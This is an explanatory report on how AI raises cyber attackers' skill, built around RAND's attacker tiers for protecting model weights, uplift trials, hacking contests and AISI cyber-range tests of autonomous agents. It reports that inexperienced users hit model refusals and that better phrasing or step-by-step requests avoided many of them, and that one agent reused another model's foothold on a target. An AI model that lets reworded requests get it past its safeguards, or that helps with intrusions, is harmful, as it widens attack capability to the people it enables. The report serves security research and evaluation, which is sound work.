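# How AI raises attackers' skill without raising their budget or access, and what this does to attacker tiers in AI security

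## How attacker tiers combine skill with money, time and access

An attacker tier is a rank on a single scale from the weakest attackers to the strongest. Security planners use such scales to decide how much protection a system needs, since a company that cannot afford to stop every attacker has to choose which ones to defend against. In AI security, the scales matter most for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

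*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why stolen weights are so valuable. The thief avoids paying for the computing power, data and engineering needed to train a leading model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The developer cannot take the weights back, and by 2024 at least one model among the most capable of its time had already leaked permanently.

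The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defences against states, is planning for a laboratory close to automating AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a laboratory's models are valuable more for the research they do inside the company than for sales to customers, and that rival states have strong reasons to steal them or to stop others from having them. Commercial self-interest gives companies reason to guard against only part of this danger. Nevo, RAND's lead author, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company's peacetime profits do not suffer if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a war, and that a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that do not.

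People outside the company therefore have a stake in how well it guards its weights, and they need a way to discuss it. Calling the weights secure means little without specifying which attackers they are secure against. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they would go about it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, asks that a threat model state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, along with the capability levels of the attackers, from novices to advanced groups. RAND gave another reason for describing attackers in a common vocabulary, which is that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements, so organisations can end up with very different ideas of what robust security takes. That is a problem when the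 public shares the loss, though it may be fine for a firm that risks only its own money.

### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND defined five attacker tiers, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. It consulted experts to develop them, and interviewed 32 people for the study, including national security officials, industry security specialists and AI company staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reproduced the definitions unchanged and applied them to a second kind of asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress.

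Each definition compares an attack with the work of a hypothetical team. An OC3 operation by outsiders, for example, is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals who spend several months on it. The table splits RAND's wording by attribute. OC3 has two rows because the tier covers two very different kinds of attacker.

| Tier | People | Expertise | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Access to the target | State resources |
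|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | None listed |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | None listed |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Experienced professionals in information security | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None | None listed |
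| OC3: insiders | No figure | Significantly less than the syndicates | No figure | No figure; significantly fewer resources than the syndicates | No separate entry | Significant, such as that of a senior researcher | None listed |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | No separate entry | Legal cover, interception of communications and more |
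| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art, in the same range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | Developed over decades | Legal cover, interception of communications and more |

Each column is an attacker attribute, a separate thing that an attacker can have more or less of. Skill is knowledge of how to find and exploit weaknesses. At the top of the scale, it includes methods that are not publicly known, such as exploiting zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The number of people affects both how much work an attacker can do and how many kinds of work. OC4 and OC5 teams, for example, include people who recruit informants and people who get into buildings.

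The budget in the table covers what the attacker spends on this one operation and excludes infrastructure, which the attacker built or bought beforehand. RAND warned that estimates of an attack's price can mislead when the attacker already has that infrastructure. An analyst might estimate that a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already maintains such tools pays far less to use one again.

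Access is a position the attacker already holds inside or near the target, such as a job, an account, a supplier contract or physical entry. Legal reach is protection from prosecution and the power to compel others by law. A state can give its operators both, and legal reach includes what RAND calls "legal cover". Intercepting traffic on communications networks often depends on the power to compel. RAND says that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that a company's weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of operating at home.

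Patience, the willingness to keep working on one chosen target for weeks, months or years, matters later in this report but has no column in the table. The time column is close, but an attacker with months to spare can spend them trying thousands of targets instead of one. RAND's definitions account for this indirectly by placing experienced hackers who run completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks in OC1, a lower tier than their skill would suggest.

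The same example shows that the tiers rank operations, not the people behind them. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks opportunistically and may count as OC3 when it commits months and a large budget to one victim. Analysts often apply the tiers to actors anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes the difference and then defines an "OC3 actor" as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. This convention is sensible for building risk models, but it leaves out that an attacker's tier depends partly on how much the attacker chooses to commit.

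The attributes in the table increase at different rates. From the lowest tier to the highest, the number of people grows a thousandfold and the budget a millionfold, so money per person rises from $1,000 to $1 million. Expertise deepens or broadens at every tier. Outsiders have no prior access up to OC3, and state resources appear only at OC4. The differences between neighbouring tiers therefore vary. OC1 and OC2 operations are each one person's work and differ mainly in skill, along with a few weeks, $9,000 and some attacker-owned infrastructure. Going from an OC3 syndicate to OC4 takes ninety more people, another $9 million and the backing of a state, none of which technical knowledge alone can provide.

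### How the tiers set the security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier of attacker each should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, and an SL2 system can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts. SL3 should hold against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 against most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

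RAND used the attacker tiers to decide which defences belong in each security level. It listed 38 attack vectors, distinct routes by which an attacker can advance towards the weights, and asked experts how feasible each one is for each tier. It then looked for the lowest tier that could plausibly use each route, and placed the defences against that route in the security level with the same number. It adjusted the result using expert judgement about how measures work together. A mistake about what a tier can do would therefore carry over into the list of defences a company thinks it needs.

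The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones are expensive. SL1 requires measures familiar to most firms, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off employees' laptops. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four such layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except during production use. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues now aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its threat model repeats the OC5 figures, which describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

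### Why RAND used a single scale

RAND wrote that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, and that "we simplify these factors into a single scale". The tiers mark thresholds along a continuum rather than separate types of attacker. Their titles, such as "cybercrime syndicates", are intuitive examples, and the definition beneath each title takes precedence over the title.

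Each tier also includes, by definition, all the capacities of the tiers below it. This lets each security level build on the one below, because a system that stops OC4 should also stop OC3. RAND's main reason for ranking attackers was that AI companies and policymakers want to tie stronger security to more capable models, which requires a scale of increasingly strong attackers. RAND told readers to find the tier that "best fits" the operation they fear, and to adapt their defences wherever that operation differs from the tier's assessed capabilities.

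Ranking attackers on a single scale is a useful simplification. An attacker with money can hire skilled people and pay for their time, and an intelligence service tends to have all the attributes at once. If the seven attributes usually rise together, one number carries most of the information in them, and a board or a regulator can work with one number. But the scale is less reliable when the attributes don't rise together, and RAND's own table contains such a case.

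OC3 groups criminal syndicates and industrial spies with disgruntled employees. These insiders have significantly less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access to things the syndicate would have to break in to see. RAND acknowledged that OC3 is more diverse than the other tiers, but kept insiders and outsiders together because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes everything needed against both. An outsider who steals an employee's credentials looks much like an insider, so limits on what employees can copy also slow down the thief.

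So OC3 groups attackers mainly by the cost of stopping them, rather than by how similar they are. Access alone can put a person of modest means in the same tier as a well-funded gang. Because insiders are in OC3, SL2 leaves them out of its threat model, although RAND described them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that thinks of SL2 as protection from everyone weaker than a crime syndicate would be wrong to assume that this includes its own staff.

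### Uplift, and uneven uplift

Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can do with AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The comparison is the important part. A chatbot that explains a hacking technique gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation through a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accordingly define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. They propose to measure it as a ratio:

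U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A U of 1 means AI made no difference. If a group completes 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks unaided and 30 per cent with AI, U is 3. When unaided performance is zero, U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag because someone who could not do the task at all now can.

Comparing weak attackers with strong ones by this ratio requires some care. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate from 2 to 10 per cent and an expert's from 50 to 90 per cent. The novice's U is 5 and the expert's is 1.8, but the expert gains 40 percentage points and the novice gains 8. Which figure matters depends on whether the worry is that new people will become dangerous or that existing attackers will succeed more often.

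Researchers also differ in what they count as "without AI". Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, describe a RAND trial that compared people who had AI tools with control groups who did not, separately at each skill level. Murray and colleagues compare whole populations of attackers with a baseline world in which AI is too weak to be useful. They also split uplift by its effect. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims.

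All of these measures track results, and we can't tell from a result which of the attacker's attributes improved. More attacks might come from greater skill, or from software that does the work of extra people. Uplift is uneven when it raises some attributes, chiefly skill, much more than others. Uneven uplift matters most for low-resource attackers, meaning individuals or small groups with little money, no state backing and no existing way into the target.

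Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. After testing newer systems, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive capability much more broadly available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

If AI lets the attacker in the first row of the table do the technical work of an experienced professional, that attacker is still one person with a few days, $1,000, no infrastructure and nobody on the inside. No row describes this combination of skill near OC3 and OC1 resources. RAND placed the insider in OC3 because of access alone, since stopping an insider costs about as much as stopping a syndicate. Whether skill alone should also place an outsider in OC3 depends on how far AI raises skill, and on how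 much an attack on a well-defended company still depends on the other columns.

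## Experiments that give AI to people with different levels of skill

The most direct way to measure how far AI raises an attacker's skill is to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and set everyone the same hacking tasks. RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Aguirre and colleagues conducted it between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026. Other researchers have watched students, reverse engineers and contest teams work with AI in smaller or less controlled studies. The results differ on who gains most, partly because the researchers measured different things.

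### The RAND trial

The institute wanted to know how AI changes the risk from attackers below the level of expert hackers. The 157 participants ranged from novices to more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI tools, so a difference between the halves too large to be luck would have to come from the AI.

The tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges. A chatbot could explain a technique or write a script, but the participant had to carry out the attack.

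The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems where people prove they have solved a problem by finding a hidden text string, the flag. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Aguirre and colleagues arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through an operation from start to finish. They recorded how far people got, whether they completed the chain and how long it took.

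AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a chain. Most estimates of its effect were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

"Insignificant" here means that luck could plausibly have produced the difference, and a real effect can easily be insignificant in a small trial. A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the 157 people had formed four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and that about half of each group finished the easiest chain. The 95 per cent margin of error on the gain at one skill level would be:

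1.96 × √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.22

The margin of error is 22 percentage points either way. Under these assumptions, an observed gain of 18 points would fit anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. A trial would need nearly 120 people in each group to detect a true gain of 18 points four times out of five. The difference between the 18-point and 5-point gains is even less certain, because both gains are uncertain. Detecting that 13-point difference equally reliably would take about 460 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,800 in all.

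The trial gives only weak evidence that novices gain more than technical people, and Aguirre and colleagues describe that evidence as limited. They note that the pattern resembles the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, where AI helps the least skilled most. A trial of this size would probably still have detected a very large effect, such as chatbots enabling most novices to finish the easiest chain.

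The harder chains are less useful for learning who gains from AI, because when hardly anyone in either group finishes, the measured uplift is close to zero at every skill level, however much the AI helped along the way. The results do show that the chatbots of 2025 were not enough to get participants like these through a difficult attack in the time allowed. Not long after, Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents could solve all of the same challenges.

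Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they could understate how much AI sped up individuals. AI may have allowed some people to finish who would otherwise have failed, and those people were probably slow, which would lower the AI group's average speed.

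### Help in getting started and help in execution

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every step.

The distinction matters because an attack can fail at any step. If an attack has four steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one, about 6 per cent of novices finish. If AI raises only the first step's chance to 90 per cent, 11 per cent finish. If it raises all four to 90 per cent, 66 per cent finish. Onboarding uplift on its own therefore increases the number of people who begin an attack by much more than the number who complete one.

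Persistence may still matter for security, because someone who gives up within an hour never finds out whether they could have completed the later steps. RAND advised companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI, and to keep patching known flaws. It also advised researchers to measure the bottlenecks, the steps where a small improvement would quickly lead to more successful attacks.

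*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes one beginner's experience. The subject, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student in Austria with about six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking contests. After practising on beginner tasks, the student attempted five challenges from a national competition using Cybersecurity AI, an open-source program that connects language models to hacking tools.

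The student solved four of the five challenges. One took an hour, compared with an average of 2.3 hours among past contestants who answered a survey. Another took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8, partly because the software could not operate a debugging tool correctly and the student had to do a calculation by hand. The student had not solved the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts. On every challenge, the student tried more approaches than the average contestant and spent less time on each approach.

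The student said the main obstacle beforehand had been not knowing "how and where to start". The AI laid out possible approaches, put the tasks in order and suggested tools. This fits the idea of onboarding uplift, but nobody knows how the student would have done without AI. The comparison group was also small, with 4 to 18 answers per challenge, and many of the 29 people surveyed used AI in their own work. The student also had the considerable advantage of six years in IT, and Schachner and Wachter warn that the result may not carry over to people without a technical background.

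### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Stronger evidence that AI narrows a skill gap comes from reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malicious software. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this work with AI assistance.

The experiment included 24 novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed one program with AI and another without it. The assistant could summarise or rename functions, identify known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer free-form questions. According to a summary by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, novices understood programs about 98 per cent faster with AI, which is an uplift ratio (U) of about 2, and matched the experts' speed. Experts showed no significant overall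 gain.

The study had fewer than a third as many participants as the RAND trial but found a clearer pattern, partly because of its design. Each participant worked both with and without AI, which largely cancels out differences in talent between people. The researchers also measured a rate of understanding, which captures partial progress that a count of completed attacks would miss.

Experts recognised standard algorithms two to three times as quickly with AI, and often spent the time they saved on unfamiliar parts of the program. But in about a fifth of sessions, participants pursued a false idea from the AI, such as a flaw that did not exist, and took up to twice as long as a result. Experts often followed these false leads too. The feature that looked for vulnerabilities was the only one associated with worse understanding, which counts against any claim that this kind of assistant made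 novices into capable attackers.

In this experiment, novices caught up with experts at understanding short programs built for a contest. It did not cover the later stages of an attack, which are finding a usable flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting that code onto the target. The RAND trial, which covered longer sequences of steps, found a much smaller effect.

### Skill at using AI, and the effect of refusals

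Skills other than hacking knowledge also affect the result. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants through a 24-hour contest on a university campus. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges so that neither people nor models could have seen the solutions. Everyone in the study had access to the same assistant, which ran several of Anthropic's Claude models. The study cannot measure uplift because it had no unaided group, but the researchers read 2,299 messages to see how people used the AI.

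Most participants delegated more of the work to the assistant than they had planned. Before the contest, 80 per cent expected to work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically ran it and reported the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggested commands.

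People with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27 per cent for people with little or none. The weakest teams often submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this rarely worked. There were exceptions, including one participant with no contest knowledge who asked the assistant to explain things, applied the answers to new tasks, and came second among those who started with no such knowledge.

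Tang and colleagues also report that experience with AI partly made up for weak hacking knowledge, with 64 per cent of people who had AI experience but weak hacking knowledge reaching intermediate or high scores. But the paper's counts of participants imply that this group had only three people, which cannot produce a figure of 64 per cent. The researchers also defined AI experience as the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so people with a lot of it had practised hacking too.

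The same models did better when software directed them. The best autonomous agent would have finished second in the contest, at a cost of under $100. Tang and colleagues conclude that vague prompts and missing context often held the human teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Expertise still improved the top result. With occasional human help, the agent solved two more challenges and would have won.

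Refusals were another obstacle that depended on the user. In the RAND trial, a model declined to answer half of the participants with AI at least once. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. In the campus contest, 91 per cent of refusals and similar safety blocks went to people with little or no experience of using AI on security tasks, who made up only 22 of the 41 participants. One of them asked outright for a target's social security number. The autonomous agents worked on the same challenges and did not have the same problem.

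Safety restrictions therefore seem to slow down inexperienced users most, and better phrasing seems to avoid many of these restrictions. The RAND estimates are for chatbots with the restrictions in place. A novice who learned how to word requests, or who used a model without restrictions, might have gained more than the novices in the trial.

### Contests in which teams chose to use AI

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, has published the largest set of figures. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 gave teams 72 hours to solve 36 challenges. The company's briefing for security managers, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision to 958 human-only teams.

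| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI teams' advantage in challenges solved was largest when all teams were compared and shrank towards the top, while their advantage in speed grew towards the top. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in loops. AI did not necessarily harm these teams, because a weak team that slowly solves a problem it would otherwise have abandoned raises its solve rate but lowers its average speed.

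The briefing's figures can also be used to roughly separate solving a first challenge from solving more. Among teams that attempted anything, 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams, a ratio of 1.6. Among teams that had solved at least one, the AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and the human-only teams 16 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. The AI teams' lead was therefore similar at both stages, whereas in the RAND trial the gains came mostly at the start. Agents that carry out steps themselves might well help more with execution than chatbots do, but the contest results can't establish this, because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those that knew how to set up an agent may have been better to begin with.

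A second problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by how they finished, so the "top 5 per cent" are the teams that did best in this contest, some of them perhaps thanks to AI. The table therefore cannot show that teams with more experience beforehand gained more. The top group is also small, at six of the 120 AI teams. The company has a commercial interest in its conclusion that firms should train their staff to direct AI. Its figures do show a clear limit on the agents, since the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges while the best human-only team solved them all.

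A later contest provides more evidence about who takes up AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams in its 2026 competition for businesses had registered agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100. The company cautions that this does not prove the agents caused the results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought AI help were those who needed it least. A randomised trial measures how AI affects people who are given it, so it doesn't show who would adopt it first. If skilled attackers adopt AI sooner, as the strong teams in this contest did, the gap between strong and weak attackers could widen for a time even if AI would help novices more.

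### What the experiments held fixed

These experiments can compare novices with experts, but they were not designed to compare skill with an attacker's other attributes. Each gave participants a target that they could reach and were allowed to attack, with a weakness the designers had planted. Nobody risked prosecution, so legal reach made no difference. A real outsider would first have to find a way to reach something vulnerable, and might search for weeks without knowing whether a usable flaw exists.

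The organisers of the RAND trial and the contests also set time limits of between eight hours and three days. The Austrian student had no deadline, but spent at most ten hours on any one problem. These periods are much shorter than the months an OC3 syndicate might spend on one company. Money mattered little where researchers supplied the AI, as in the RAND trial and the campus contest. It may have mattered in the Hack The Box contests, where some teams could have paid for better agents than others.

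The study also had no defenders who could detect an attack and respond to it, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend including them in future tests. Against such defenders, an attacker may need to move slowly and replace any infrastructure they block, which requires patience and money as well as knowledge.

A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect on skill because it holds participants' other attributes, such as access and time, equal. To learn how skill combines with these attributes, researchers would have to vary one of them along with AI. For example, they could give half of the novices a working employee login, or let half return to the same target over several weeks. If AI helped the novices with a login far more than those without one, that would suggest that access still limits what an outsider can do with better skills.

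## Tests of AI agents run by people without hacking skill

In a RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly all of the human participants failed the harder challenges. RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which are models that run tools and carry out many steps by themselves. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in all.

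The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That goes slightly beyond what they tested, because they ran the tests themselves and knew that every challenge had a solution. A real novice might think a hung process meant the challenge couldn't be solved. Still, restarting a stuck program doesn't take hacking skill, and a chatbot can help with the installation, which Sperisen and colleagues see as the main remaining barrier for non-technical users.

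The researchers saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. The total cost may therefore be a little lower than it would have been with fresh targets. Outside the laboratory, this behaviour would make it riskier for a company to clean up only partly after a break-in.

### Why the agents succeeded where people with chatbots failed

The retest does not contradict the trial, because RAND changed both the models and how they were used. The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025, about six months before Opus 4.6. In the retest, Claude Code also ran the commands, interpreted the output and decided what to try next, which participants had to do themselves in the trial.

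RAND did not report running the older models as agents or the newer ones as chatbots, so the retest can't show how much each change contributed. Other evidence suggests that both mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on security tasks and compares them with the time human experts would need. It uses the same simple agent software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so that differences come mostly from the models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives an estimate made that February. The length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, six months of progress multiplies the length by:

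2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than the trend predicted.

The campus contest provides evidence about the other change. An autonomous agent there did better than nearly all the teams that used the same models as a chat assistant. An agent reads the output of its own commands, so it doesn't rely on a person to pass on the context it needs.

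### Novices running code that AI wrote

A model can write the attack code and leave a person to run it, which falls between giving advice and carrying out the whole attack. Che, Poveda and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, using models from mid-2025. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who depends on code written by others. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, divided each into smaller steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

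Ten models rarely refused when asked for help one step at a time, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most of them wrote functionally complete code.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with the AI-written code and some with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, it would come out ahead in at least seven tasks about 4 per cent of the time.

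A second analysis, which compared the size of the effect across tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, with a confidence interval of 46 to 72 per cent. A result of 50 per cent would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for a conclusive result.

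Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of their gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

A gain of less than one step is small compared with the result of RAND's retest. The novices still had to run the code and deal with whatever went wrong. The study also gave the novices a plan, because the researchers had already divided each task into steps that experts had checked. An agent has to work out its own plan, and AISI has tested that ability over much longer attacks.

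### Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. The range it has used most, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

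In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original tests of The Last Ones used a standard agent program with ordinary security tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the price of such a run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

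In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table also includes AISI's May results, its first test of GPT-5.5 (reported by The Decoder), and a later test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 published by NIST, the American standards agency.

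| Model | The Last Ones: full completions | The Last Ones: average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's May report | About 22 in the first test | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | No figure | 3 of 10 |
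| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | No figure |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with 26 to 88 per cent. The newer Mythos version's higher score on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although its success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. The average number of steps completed distinguishes the models better, but the steps are not equal amounts of work. TechInformed notes that the later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3's 17 steps probably represent less than half of the work in the attack.

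AISI also found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the token limit. An operator can buy more tokens without knowing anything about security.

By mid-2026 the range was becoming too easy. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on average came close to finishing all 32 steps.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches individual machines for attacks.

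Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, so it has no fixed number of steps to count. A run succeeded if the model gained administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models did this in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
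|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 74 per cent under these conditions, which is far more reliable than any result in the earlier table.

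GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered The Last Ones but then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which its successor solved every time. Both Zero Energy results would have been hard to predict from performance on the other range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

The models started with a computer that could reach the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave them only the objective. It reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is closer to the work of an experienced professional than of someone running other people's code.

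### How much the operator's skill still matters

In RAND's retest and on AISI's ranges, the model supplied nearly all the security knowledge. A person with no such knowledge can therefore direct attacks that would take an expert many hours, if they have a suitable model and a target like those in the tests. These results are much stronger evidence that AI can replace an attacker's own skill than the small, uncertain gains in the chatbot trial.

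However, neither organisation compared novices with experts running the same agent. AISI expects that a human steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The earlier contests also suggest that skill helps, since human help improved the best agent's result on the campus and Mitchell reported the largest gains in speed among elite teams. An operator's skill may therefore matter little for completing a given attack but still affect how far the strongest attackers can go.

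The testing company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". A novice who relies entirely on such a model would presumably fail at them as well.

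The operator also needs a model that won't refuse the requests. AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse for the Zero Energy tests, so members of the public might not get the same results from the same models. RAND's retest is better evidence of what the public could do because it used publicly available models, although its challenges were easier.

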